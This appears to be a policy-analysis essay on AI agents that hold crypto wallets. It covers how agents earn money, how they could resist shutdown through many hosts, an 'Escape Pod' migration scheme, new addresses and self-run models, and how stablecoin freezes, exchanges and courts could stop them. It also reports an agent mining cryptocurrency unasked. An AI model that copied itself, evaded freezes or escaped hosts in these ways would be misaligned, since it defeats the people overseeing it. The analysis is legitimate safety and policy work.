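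This wasn't a controlled experiment. The researchers changed the software throughout, often at the agents' request, and removed a standard instruction that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4. Stronger models have come out since and might earn more.

Some agents have found customers by writing to them. In September 2026 an agent that described itself as about 12 days old emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, looking for freelance work to pay for its use of a language model. Shevlin's post about the email got more than a million views, and one reader hired the agent for $8 (Bronsdon 2026, *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*). He was buying a novelty, and fewer people will want one if emails like this become common.

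Trading might seem a more natural way for a program with a wallet to earn money. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) looked for agents that trade. One of the three researchers belongs to IC3, the research initiative that published the survey by Allen and colleagues, and the other two work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm. They started with 1,900 crypto projects tagged as AI, identified 1,035 that dealt with trading or investment, and chose ten to examine closely, favouring large projects of different types.

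Only three of the ten projects actively traded with pooled money. Two used passive strategies, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the projects had public wallets, but the researchers couldn't tell whether a program or a person had started a given transaction. They also interviewed the teams behind ElizaOS and Virtuals, another platform for launching agents. Both said real autonomous trading was rare, and the ElizaOS team said language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. This finding comes from these interviews and ten hand-picked projects, so it doesn't show how common autonomous trading is among all 1,900.

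For the financial results, Yu and colleagues followed eleven agent treasuries on Solana and the 925,323 wallets that had held the agents' tokens. They counted a rise in a wallet's daily balance as a purchase and a fall as a sale, both at that day's median price, and matched each sale with the oldest tokens the wallet still held. If a holder buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $2, then sells 100 at $3, they would match the sale with the $1 tokens and count a $200 profit. If the price then falls to 50 cents, the remaining tokens have lost $150 on paper, and the holder's overall gain is $50.

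By the end of February 2026, the token holders had together lost $191.7 million by this measure, while the treasuries had gained $34.3 million. Most holders lost money, and the top 1% of those who profited made 81.4% of the gains. The holders' losses don't directly measure how well the agents traded. The treasury figure is also an imperfect measure of trading skill, because the method doesn't distinguish gifts from purchases. It shows a loss for Truth Terminal's treasury, probably because it counts donated memecoins as if the bot had bought them at full price.

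The study also shows that a token's market value is a poor guide to an agent's runway. The tokens of Axelrod, one of the trading agents, were once worth $22.7 million, but its treasury never held more than $2,244, enough to pay $60 a day for 37 days. Treasuries that hold memecoins can also shrink quickly. The agent tokens in the study fell by an average of 93% from their peaks. If the agent with $5,000 had kept it in a token that fell that much, it would have been left with $350, enough for less than nine days at a loss of $40 a day.

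The LessWrong essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* argues that agents which earn more than they spend will survive, then copy themselves, and then evolve as the better earners multiply. An agent with a steady surplus of $40 a day could indeed give a copy $600, OpenLife's starting balance, every 15 days, but sustaining a surplus is the hard part. Spore.fun's original agent came closest, during a memecoin boom and with developers protecting it from snipers, and its thirteen descendants all died.

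### Why a wallet does not make an agent independent

Allen and colleagues list as a misconception the claim that a wallet lets an agent survive on its own and therefore makes it autonomous. In their terms, a wallet provides neither "intelligence autonomy", the ability to decide independently, nor "execution autonomy", the ability to resist tampering and shutdown. They call paying without a person's approval automation instead, and ordinary financial companies can offer that too.

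A smart contract that pays out a fixed sum every Friday has a lot of execution autonomy but no intelligence. An automaton has the intelligence to decide what work to look for, and it pays its bills automatically. But if Conway Cloud is its only host, it has little execution autonomy, because one company can switch it off even when it has enough money to pay.

The same survey nevertheless warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may also have wallets and social media accounts. Someone could release one on purpose, or an agent built to serve customers could escape its restrictions and copy itself. Such an agent could be dangerous even without a malicious goal, because having money and continuing to run help it achieve almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone would detect such an agent and shut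 it down if it ran on a network where no single party had the authority to intervene.

The warning is compatible with their argument about wallets because the two concern different agents. A wallet does not stop an agent's only host from switching it off. But if the agent also has copies of its program and many possible hosts, no single host can shut it down, because each controls only its own machines. The copies and alternative hosts make the agent resistant to shutdown, and the wallet lets it pay for them. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) attributes a similar view to later work by Hu and Rong, that an agent's autonomy depends on infrastructure as well as on its model's capability.

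An agent that can ask many hosts will probably find one that accepts it, even if each is likely to refuse. As a rough example, suppose twenty hosts decide independently and each has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty refuse is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the agent has about an 88% chance of finding a host.

The calculation fails if the hosts, or the agent itself, rely on a common supplier. Conway Cloud offers Claude, GPT and Gemini, whose makers could cut off an agent wherever it ran. It also offers Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, so its maker can't cut off an agent that runs its own copy. One of OpenLife's six agents already used a local model, Google's Gemma. An agent that runs its own model needs a powerful enough machine and may have to settle for a less capable model. Agents that pay in stablecoins also depend on the coin's issuer, which could block their payments.

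An agent would also be harder to stop if it had a ready-made way to move. The OpenLife agents devised what they called an Escape Pod, which lets an encrypted copy of an agent migrate once the group agrees that its host has died. The purpose was mutual aid, but the same arrangement would help an agent whose host had switched it off deliberately. The researchers could still halt every agent, and they had seen no attempts to seize resources or get around containment.

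### Hosts that do not ask for a name

Identity checks are one of the main obstacles for an agent trying to buy its own computing. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, measured whether models could do the separate tasks involved in copying themselves to outside computers. According to Allen and colleagues, the models of the time could do many of these tasks, including setting up machines at cloud companies, but could not complete the whole process and had particular trouble with identity verification.

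In August 2026 Allen and colleagues, citing this result, still described agents copying themselves to outside computers as out of reach. However, the models in those tests date from 2025 or earlier, and Allen and colleagues also cite an estimate by the research group METR that the length of the tasks agents can finish on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenLife provides more recent evidence on money and accounts, though it was not designed to test replication. In 2026 its agents still needed people to open accounts for them and pay most of their costs.

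A better model may learn to pass an identity check, but an agent can also use a host that doesn't have one. Conway Cloud advertises servers and models that can be bought with stablecoins, without an account or identification. When Christopher wrote about it in February 2026, the service had not yet shown that it could do this at a meaningful scale. Hu and Rong describe a wider group of marketplaces where people rent out spare machines for cryptocurrency and buyers don't need permission. Their examples are Filecoin for storage, and Render Network and io.net for processing power. Individual providers may still set their own conditions.

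A host without identity checks can ban an agent's address but may have trouble keeping the agent out. The agent can generate a new address for free, move some coins there and return as a different customer. To stop this, the host would have to recognize the agent by its behaviour or start checking customers' identities, which would drive away the people who chose it for its lack of checks.

For now, agents' spending is still mostly limited because they have little money, have few hosts to choose from and usually rely on people when something breaks. The shortage of money seems the least dependable of these limits. OpenLife's agents needed only $15 a day, which any sympathetic or careless person could provide. The limited choice of hosts will matter more if agents begin to receive gifts like Truth Terminal's and hold the keys to their own wallets.

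Spending limits also don't stop an agent from using computing it hasn't paid for. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent in training had begun mining cryptocurrency without being asked. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a research prototype of a computer virus that runs its AI model on the machines it infects. Such a program doesn't pay for computing, so how long it can run doesn't depend on the money in its wallet, and the machines' owners can cut it off only once they notice it.

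## Stablecoin freezes, exchange checks and the Bybit theft

If an agent holds its own key and can find a willing host, most of the people who could otherwise limit its spending can't. The companies that issue and exchange its coins may still be able to stop it. How well they can do so matters to Marino and Juels's argument (2025, revised 2026) that giving agents cryptocurrency creates kinds of harm that giving them ordinary money does not.

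The argument rests on four properties of blockchains: sovereignty, immutability, pseudonymity and trustless transactions. Sovereignty means that no bank or government can halt a payment or freeze an account. Immutability means that nobody can alter the ledger or, in most cases, the code of a smart contract. Pseudonymity means that the ledger shows addresses and amounts but no names, so outsiders may not know whether an address belongs to a person or a program. Trustless transactions are deals between parties who have no reason to trust each other. A smart contract holds the money and pays it out automatically once the seller has delivered.

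From these properties, Marino and Juels derive three kinds of harm. "Autonomy" covers harm that continues because nobody can stop or undo an agent's payments. Some of those payments may look innocent, as when an agent trades coins normally and spends the profit on computers for a cyberattack. "Anonymity" means authorities may be unable to trace a fraud to the agent behind it, or may never notice the agent among human traders. Researchers would then also struggle to find out how common such agents are.

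"Automaticity" concerns suppliers and accomplices. A criminal may hesitate to work for a stranger who might not pay, but a contract that already holds the reward removes that worry. Other suppliers, such as companies that rent out computers, might never learn that their customer was a program. Marino and Juels extend their pyramid scheme example by imagining that the agent bets on the deaths of politicians, then posts a contract with a bounty for killing them. The contract could still attract killers after someone shut the agent down.

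Marino and Juels anticipate the objection that these crimes already exist and only the culprit is new. They reply that agents can operate at a much larger scale than people, are prone to errors, and may seek money to pursue some other goal. That is a fair answer about the agents, but the argument also depends on whether anyone can block the money.

They concede three exceptions: exchanges, custodial wallets and the controls that issuers build into stablecoins. Where these work, the harms are milder, and several of their proposed defences rely on them. They also warn that users can choose exchanges and issuers with lax rules. The stablecoin exception could be very large for agents, because those that buy services online pay mostly in stablecoins.

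### How an issuer blocks an address

A stablecoin is essentially a table inside a smart contract that lists how many tokens each address has. To pay someone 100 USDC, an agent signs an instruction to the contract, which subtracts 100 from the agent's entry and adds 100 to the payee's. The contract also contains a blacklist that the issuer controls. If the agent's address is on it, the transfer fails. The agent still has its key and the tokens still appear at its address, but it can't spend them.

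The two largest stablecoins are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. In *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, Daodu (2026) explains that an address on Tether's blacklist can't send USDT, while Circle's blacklist blocks USDC transactions at the address. Neither blacklist affects other tokens there. If Tether stops only outgoing payments, customers can keep paying a blacklisted agent in USDT without knowing that it can't use the money.

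A stablecoin issuer needs only an address to freeze the coins held there, not the holder's name or key. It can therefore freeze the coins of a permanently sealed agent that even its builders can't stop.

The issuer blacklists an address by sending a transaction to its own contract. The freeze takes effect when the network includes that transaction in a block. On 9 November 2026, Tether blocked five addresses within a single Ethereum block, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026). The largest held about 13.25 million USDT.

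A freeze is much less selective than a spending limit. It stops every payment in one token from one address, whether the agent is buying a weapon or paying for its electricity. It doesn't affect the agent's other addresses until the issuer finds and freezes those too.

Most freezes also seem to last. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, reports that Tether has taken only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses off the list. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens, and in 2025 it destroyed more than half of them. Some holders who are still blacklisted may never have appealed, so the low removal rate doesn't show how often an honest holder's appeal would fail.

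Daodu points out that issuers can blacklist any wallet that has received stolen tokens, even if the owner didn't know they were stolen. Agents that sell to strangers face this risk, because a thief could spend stolen USDC at an agent's online shop. If Circle then blocked the shop's address, the agent would probably need a person to argue its case.

### Who can order a freeze

The issuer decides when to use its blacklist, because the stablecoin's contract doesn't check for a court order. Tether (2026) says it routinely freezes funds in response to lawful requests from authorities in the United States and abroad. In April 2026 the company froze $344 million at two addresses after several US authorities shared information about them.

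Tether's freeze of $344 million in USDT brought the total it had frozen to more than $4.4 billion, including over $2.1 billion in cooperation with US authorities, according to yyctrader's *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*. In October, Tether froze another $1.57 billion after a theft from the exchange Binance, which raises the total to about $6 billion, not counting its other freezes since April.

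Tether freezes smaller holdings as well as enormous ones. EMM Legal counts 4,858 addresses frozen in twelve months, holding more than $2.24 billion in total, or an average of about $461,000 each. A few very large freezes pull this average up, so many of the addresses must have held less. Tether could therefore freeze an agent's address even if it held only a few hundred thousand dollars.

Issuers differ in how readily they freeze funds. In April 2026, DL News' *Tether helps US feds by freezing $344m in USDT tied to crime* noted that Circle had been criticized for freezing too slowly. Six months later, in the Binance case, Circle worked with law enforcement to freeze about $800 million on the day of the theft.

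The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, requires issuers to be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy their tokens, and to do so when a court or an authorized federal agency lawfully orders it. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision. American trading platforms can offer a foreign issuer's coin only if the issuer is able and willing to obey such orders. The act also puts issuers under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, so they must have programs to identify customers and report suspicious activity.

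Such an order can stop an agent only after somebody has found its address and a legal reason to block it. The address may be hard to find if the agent has many, and a legal reason may be even harder to find if strangers gave the agent its money and it spends the money on lawful things.

### What an exchange checks

An exchange usually knows more about its customers than a stablecoin issuer knows about its token holders. Know-your-customer rules require an exchange to establish who a customer is before letting them trade, typically by asking for a name, an address and an identity document. The exchange checks the name against sanctions lists and can refuse to open the account.

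When coins arrive at an exchange, its software checks the sending address and traces earlier payments through the public ledger, looking for addresses that investigators have linked to thefts or that appear on sanctions lists. The exchange can't prevent the transfer, but it holds the key to the receiving address, so it can keep the coins there without crediting the customer's account while its staff investigate.

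A customer who wants dollars faces more checks. The exchange sells the coins and pays the proceeds into a bank account, which it normally expects to be in the customer's name. It may ask how the customer got the money, particularly if the sum is large or the account is new. The bank also applies its own rules and can reject or return the transfer.

An AI agent has no passport, so it would normally use an account that a person had opened, as with Coinbase for Agents. The exchange checks the owner's identity, and the owner has to answer its questions. An agent without a cooperative owner needs somebody else to open an account, or an exchange that doesn't check its customers' identities.

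The security company Hacken reports that about $200 million from the Bybit theft passed through one such exchange, eXch, before it shut down. German authorities dismantled it, but much of the damage had already happened.

Even a careful exchange can let stolen money through. After the Binance theft, Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, warned that a wallet which looks clean today may receive stolen coins hours later, and that "one-off checks and static lists won't catch it" (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Exchanges therefore have to keep checking addresses they have already approved.

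Marino and Juels suggest that exchanges and wallet companies also watch for transaction patterns that indicate an AI agent. This might help them notice an agent nobody had reported, but they could not tell from the patterns alone whether it was doing anything wrong, and millions of harmless programs also trade.

### Bybit's stolen ether

In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion, nearly all of it in ether, from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The theft is a hard test of the exceptions Marino and Juels concede, because the thieves were skilled and the stolen coins had no issuer to freeze them.

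The wallet was a Safe account that needed several people's signatures. According to Hacken, the attackers had tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed transactions. The signers approved a transaction that looked legitimate but gave the attackers control of the wallet. Requiring a person's signature protects an agent's money only if the person can see what they are signing.

Researchers reported identifying the first addresses within 18 minutes, but the authorities then had to wait for the thieves to bring coins to a business that could freeze them. This sometimes worked. About $150,000, or one ten-thousandth of the stolen total, reached an exchange that recognized where it had come from, and the authorities froze and seized it.

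The thieves laundered most of the rest, which was at least two thirds of the stolen money. Elliptic found that the laundered total had passed $1 billion within six months, or by about August 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing*.

Bybit's own tracking site used a stricter measure, counting only funds that had "gone dark", meaning investigators could no longer follow them. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* reports that more than $868 million had gone dark, leaving less than 40% of the stolen funds traceable or frozen. The two figures are compatible, because investigators can sometimes still follow money after a thief has laundered it.

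The latest figures are for August 2026, almost eighteen months after the theft. Bybit (2026) reported that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that more than 28 exchanges and custodians were holding another $30.5 million. Together this is about 5% of what the thieves took, so seeing the coins on a public ledger was evidently not enough to stop most of them.

Bybit has also sued North Korea and the Lazarus Group, the hacking group US authorities blame for the theft. A federal court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids anyone holding identified stolen assets from moving them. An exchange with an office and a licence has good reason to obey the order, but someone who holds the private key can still move the coins.

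### Binance's stolen stablecoins

Bybit's loss was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until 29 October 2026, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it had also blamed for the Bybit theft. According to BNN Bloomberg's *World’s biggest crypto heist* (2026), most of the theft took around 20 minutes, and the hackers were able to make Binance's wallets send them the coins. This time, a large part of what they stole was in stablecoins.

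Less than an hour after the theft, Binance's founder thanked Tether and Circle for freezing about $1.8 billion. *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance* (White, 2026) reports that by that evening Tether had frozen at least $1.567 billion (89%) of the $1.768 billion in stolen USDT, and Circle had frozen about $800 million (97%) of the $823 million in stolen USDC.

The total grew slowly after the first day. Binance soon said that about $3 billion had been frozen on blockchains. The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) gives a total of more than $2.7 billion for 12 November. By 23 November, the US government had helped freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). These totals may differ in what they include, but all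 are close to half of the stolen money, compared with 5% for Bybit.

The thieves and the investigators were at least as capable as in 2025, so the difference is probably due mainly to what the thieves stole. Tether and Circle alone froze $2.37 billion. If Binance's wallets had held only bitcoin and ether, neither company could have frozen any of the stolen funds.

Other companies and networks froze smaller amounts, some of them in coins that are not stablecoins. World Liberty Financial, a company backed by President Trump, blocked 48 million of its own WLFI tokens, worth about $2.4 million. More surprisingly, Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, froze 8,425 ether, worth about $19 million. It did this through its Security Council, which can make emergency changes. A council like this may be able to freeze even ether, at least on its own network.

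The FBI published the thieves' addresses and asked the industry to block them. Aave, a lending service built on smart contracts, paused some of its markets to keep the thieves from borrowing against stolen coins. Several other platforms replied that they were decentralized and couldn't stop anyone from making a transaction. Greig reports that within days the thieves had converted most of the assets they still controlled to ether.

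### Thieves and agents

Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson judged that software, probably not an AI agent, was moving the Binance money under human supervision. The transactions were still too fast for defenders to follow easily. An agent could run the same kind of software, so people who want to freeze its coins can expect to have minutes rather than days. The type of coin would also matter, because an issuer's blacklist works the same way on an agent's holdings as on those of a government's hackers.

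North Korea has advantages that an agent would lack. It has nearly a decade of practice, and a researcher who tracks its hackers told Greig that they quickly pass stolen coins to criminal groups, which then bear the risk of a freeze. An agent would have to find such partners itself. Marino and Juels think smart contracts would make this easier, but Lobstar Wilde, AIxbt and the OpenLife agents did not do it. An agent also depends on servers, whose owners can switch it off.

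In other ways an agent would have an easier time than the thieves. The thieves had to make more than a billion dollars usable, which meant dealing with many businesses that might recognize the coins. The OpenLife agents, by comparison, ran on $15 a day. An agent that can buy computing with cryptocurrency may never need to use an exchange.

The Bybit and Binance thefts also had victims who raised the alarm, and investigators who knew which addresses to watch. If strangers give an agent memecoins, as they did with Truth Terminal, nobody has lost anything. The FBI would not publish the agent's address, exchange software would find no link to a crime, and Tether would have little reason to freeze its USDT. Bybit's 5% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of an agent's money anyone could stop. The share might be higher for an inexperienced agent with stolen coins, and zero for an agent that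 acquired its coins lawfully and had done nothing illegal since.

### An agent with $1 million

Suppose an agent holds the keys to $400,000 in USDC, $350,000 in a memecoin and $250,000 in bitcoin. It has begun paying people to commit fraud, and the police want to stop it from spending.

If the police know the agent's address, they can start by asking Circle to blacklist it. The $400,000 in USDC then stops moving within minutes. Signing again or moving to a new host won't help the agent, because the USDC contract will reject transfers from that address wherever the agent runs. But if the agent has split its USDC between four addresses and the police know only one, Circle may block $100,000 and leave $300,000 available.

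Probably no one can freeze the memecoin. But some tokens, such as WLFI, let their creators freeze them, so the police should read the memecoin's contract to check. They can also ask exchanges not to accept the coin from the agent. Few shops take memecoins, so the agent has to sell them before it can pay most bills. Selling all of them at once might bring in much less than $350,000. If the agent takes the proceeds in USDC, Circle can block those too.

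No company or council can freeze the bitcoin at its address. The police have to wait for the agent to send it to someone who will cooperate. An exchange could hold the coins on arrival, and a seller could refuse to deliver or could report the purchase. If the agent pays a seller who doesn't care where the money came from, nobody stops the payment. If the agent instead holds a token on another blockchain that represents bitcoin stored by a company, the company could refuse to hand over the real coins.

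After Circle's freeze, the agent would still have $600,000 in listed value. At the $60 a day used in earlier examples, its bitcoin alone would pay for computing for more than eleven years if the price held steady and its host accepted bitcoin. The freeze would take away the money the agent could spend most easily and make large purchases harder.

The police would have much less trouble if all three assets were in an account at an exchange, which could lock the whole $1 million at once. But an honest owner can also lose access to money held at an exchange. Binance halted withdrawals for several days after the theft, and an agent that kept all its money there could not have paid its bills in cryptocurrency. Binance did promise to cover its customers' losses, whereas an owner whose own key leaks usually has nobody to repay them.

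### When sellers take stablecoins directly

Exchanges can limit an agent's spending mainly because most sellers want ordinary money. If a cloud company accepts only dollars, an agent with USDC has to find someone who will exchange it for dollars. If the company accepts USDC, the agent can pay it directly, without an exchange seeing the transaction. Sites that use x402 already sell to agents this way. Marino and Juels expect the growing use of stablecoins to reduce people's need for exchanges.

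Allen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that cryptocurrency was still not widely used for payments. An agent can buy data and computing with stablecoins but would have trouble renting an office or hiring an accountant. For those, it still needs an exchange, a payment company or a person willing to help.

As more sellers accept stablecoins, issuers will gain power over agents. A customer rejected by one exchange can try another, but a USDC payment goes through Circle's contract whichever seller the agent pays. The agent could switch to another stablecoin before a freeze, but only if its sellers accept that coin.

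Issuers are poorly placed to use this power carefully. An exchange knows its customer's name and can ask about a strange payment before acting. Circle knows its direct customers, but its tokens then pass among people and programs it has never dealt with. It may learn of a dangerous agent only when the police contact it, and its blacklist can only stop the agent's spending completely, not slow it.

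Marino and Juels propose something closer to a spending limit. A platform that can already freeze funds could require evidence that a human had approved any payment that looked abnormal, such as a fingerprint or face check in a phone app. Ordinary purchases would go through as before. An issuer would need to decide which payments count as abnormal and who may approve them, and Marino and Juels warn that an agent might trick that person into agreeing. If an agent had no owner, its unusual payments would fail because nobody could approve them.

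## Tornado Cash and the rules for wallets without a custodian

No issuer or exchange can freeze ether that an agent keeps at its own address, so a court that wants to stop the agent from spending it has to find a person it can order to act. Courts in the United States and the Netherlands have faced a version of this problem with Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that nobody can change or switch off. Tornado Cash is the closest precedent for an AI agent that nobody controls, though it is not an AI agent itself.

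### A program without an owner

Tornado Cash is a mixer, which blends many people's coins to hide where each payment came from. Some people use mixers simply for privacy, because the ledger is public, but thieves use them too. Blockworks notes that US authorities have linked Tornado Cash to North Korean money laundering.

A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, in a contract's pool and saves a secret number. Later they give the contract a new address and a zero-knowledge proof that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The contract then pays 1 ether to the new address. If 100 people have each deposited 1 ether, an outsider has a 1% chance of guessing which deposit the payment came from. The amounts have to be equal because otherwise anyone could match a withdrawal of 3.72 ether with a deposit of 3.72. A new address usually has no ether for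 the network's fee, so the user can pay a relayer, a third party who submits the withdrawal for them.

According to the law firm BCLP, Tornado Cash's sponsors made it permanently impossible for anyone to control the mixing code. Even the people who wrote the code can't block a withdrawal.

In 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on OFAC's sanctions list. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024), the listing included its website and certain wallet addresses, and barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash at all. The order could restrict what people did, but the smart contracts kept paying anyone who supplied a valid proof.

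Six users sued, arguing that the unchangeable contracts were not "property" under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind the sanctions, so OFAC had no authority to block them. They lost in the district court and appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The court ruled for the users on 26 November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*).

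The judges first decided that they did not have to defer to OFAC's definition of property, because the Supreme Court had recently ended that kind of deference to agencies. According to Mondaq, they then gave the word its ordinary meaning, something "capable of being owned". An owner can control a thing and keep others from using it. Nobody can change or remove these contracts or shut anyone out of them, so nobody owns them, including their creators. 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024) adds that the contracts did not fit the Treasury's own regulatory definitions.

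OFAC lifted all its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal.

### What the ruling left open

BCLP thinks the ruling may be narrow. Many services that call themselves decentralized belong to groups of token holders who can still change how the service works, and the court's reasoning would probably not protect those services. The ruling also binds federal courts in only three states, and it interprets a law that Congress could amend.

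For an agent, it matters more that the ruling was about contracts, not the coins inside them. People buy, sell and steal ether, so it passes the court's test for property much more easily than code that anyone may use. But if the key is sealed in hardware, only a program can move the ether or stop others from moving it. No court seems to have decided who, if anyone, owns coins held this way.

IEEPA also applies only to property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has an interest. The Treasury could say that North Korea had an interest in coins its hackers sent through a mixer. For an agent of unknown origin, the Treasury would have to find a foreign person or organization behind it.

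### The developers on trial

The authorities also prosecuted the people who wrote Tornado Cash. In May 2024, a Dutch district court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, who had created it with two others, to five years and four months in prison. Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary, says in *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024) that he developed and maintained a tool people used to launder over $2 billion. The indictment had put the amount at $1.2 billion.

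The court found that Pertsev "consciously accepted the significant chance" that the ether people deposited came from crime, according to the translation quoted in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. It did not have to find that he wanted to help thieves. The same reasoning could easily extend to someone who runs an agent, learns that it sometimes cheats people, and leaves it running.

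Pertsev appealed within days, and Cointelegraph's *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid appeal* reports that a court later let him out of prison while he worked on the case. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, argues that the district court was wrong to hold him responsible for letting criminals use the mixer. She discussed the appeal at Dutch Blockchain Week, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) by the DeFi Education Fund, which lobbies for crypto developers. There seems to be no public ruling on the appeal yet.

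In New York, prosecutors accused Roman Storm, another of the founders, of helping criminals launder more than $1 billion. The verdict form of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) lists three conspiracy charges: to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate IEEPA. In August 2025 the jury convicted him of the unlicensed business conspiracy but could not agree on the other two charges.

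Storm asked the judge to acquit him, and she heard arguments in April 2026. By late August she had not ruled, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). She set a retrial for 26 April 2027 on the two unresolved charges, which carry up to 40 years in prison. The charge on which the jury convicted him carries up to five years and a fine of up to $250,000.

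Storm's lawyers have pointed the court to a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible when some customers used its service to pirate music. Storm also complains that Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency and helped the government build its case, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022. This shows that a company working against crypto crime took part in the service, but it doesn't bear directly on his guilt.

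Neither case stopped the contracts. A court can punish a developer but can't restore control the developer gave up. Likewise, it could imprison the builder of a permanently sealed agent while the agent went on spending.

### Duties for companies that deal with wallets

Ordinary people who hold their own keys have few duties under money-laundering rules, which apply mostly to the companies they deal with. In March 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, issued guidance that treated "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not "users". Money transmitters must register, check their customers and report suspicious activity. Allen and colleagues explain that users include ordinary holders, as well as miners who spend the coins they have mined.

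FinCEN's May 2019 guidance treats a company that holds customers' keys and moves coins for them as a money transmitter. Someone who pays for their own purchases from an "unhosted" wallet, one whose key they hold themselves, is not a transmitter. The guidance also covers businesses that mix customers' coins, but not people who only supply mixing software. Some lawyers thought the Tornado Cash charges contradicted this guidance, but the jury still convicted Storm.

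In December 2020 FinCEN proposed going further by requiring banks and money transmitters to verify customers' identities and keep records for transfers of more than $3,000 to or from an unhosted wallet, and to report transfers above $10,000. Ostroff, writing for the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, says crypto companies widely opposed the rule and called it unfeasible. The Treasury withdrew it in 2024. CryptoSlate (2026) dates the withdrawal to 12 April and Ostroff dates it to 19 August, perhaps because the Treasury recorded the decision in spring and announced it later.

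The European Union does have such a rule. Since 30 December 2024, Regulation 2023/1113 has required crypto companies to collect the names of the sender and recipient when a customer moves coins to or from a self-hosted wallet, the EU's term for an unhosted one. If the transfer exceeds €1,000, the company must also check whether the customer owns or controls that wallet. The regulation does not apply when two people pay each other directly from their own wallets.

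A company can check this by asking the customer to sign a short message with the wallet's key. An agent's software can sign it too, so the signature doesn't show whether a person or a program will decide how to spend the money.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, also places most duties on intermediaries. In March 2026, FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) confirmed that payments between unhosted wallets are not explicitly subject to its controls, with some exceptions such as sanctions. A person who makes wallet hardware or software is not covered either, unless they also run a service such as an exchange. The report is not binding, but it describes stricter measures that some countries and companies have adopted:

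- Some exchanges cap the amount a customer can send to an unhosted wallet.
- Singapore expects crypto companies to take extra precautions, such as allowing customers to transfer coins only to wallets of their own.
- Germany licensed a company to issue a euro token on condition that it verify who owns an unhosted wallet before redeeming tokens from it.
- Some authorities refuse licences to platforms that allow transfers to unhosted wallets at all.

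Such rules can limit how much money an agent receives from an exchange, but not gifts that strangers send from their own wallets, as they did to Truth Terminal.

### Three agents in court

Suppose three agents each hold $100,000 in ether, and each has cheated a customer out of $20,000. Each customer sues to get the money back.

The first agent belongs to a woman who holds the private key and lets the agent spend up to a daily cap. She bought the ether, and it remains hers even though the agent can spend some of it. She is the obvious person to sue, though a criminal conviction would usually require proof that she knew about the fraud or intended it. The court can order her to sign a payment of $20,000 and can fine or jail her if she refuses. It can also take the money from her bank account. FinCEN's guidance would treat her as a user as long as the agent spends her own money. If she used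 the agent to move other people's coins as a business, she might need to register as a money transmitter.

The second agent runs on a company's server, but its key is sealed so that nobody at the company can read it. The agent can't legally own the ether, because no major jurisdiction is known to let an AI own property. If the company put in the $100,000, it has the best claim to the ether. If strangers sent the coins, a court would have to decide whom they meant to benefit, and it could not choose the agent. Truth Terminal's supporters avoided part of this problem by setting up a foundation, the Truth Collective, which can own property.

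Wu (2026) argues in *Where AI meets blockchain* that existing regulation can assign responsibility to a company that deploys an agent. The customer could therefore win $20,000 from the company's other assets. But if the company's only asset is a rented server, a judgment against it may be worth very little. The court can't make the company sign a payment from the agent's wallet, and switching off the server might destroy the only copy of the key. A better order would require the company to keep the server running while experts look for a way to change the program. If the company had deliberately removed every way to change it, the judge might have little sympathy for the company, but the court still couldn't move the coins.

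An anonymous developer released the third agent, which rents computing from whichever host accepts it. The developer may legally own the ether but would have to come forward to claim it, and could then be sued. Until then, the customer has a claim to the $20,000 but nobody to sue. Wu calls responsibility for agents like this "unresolved".

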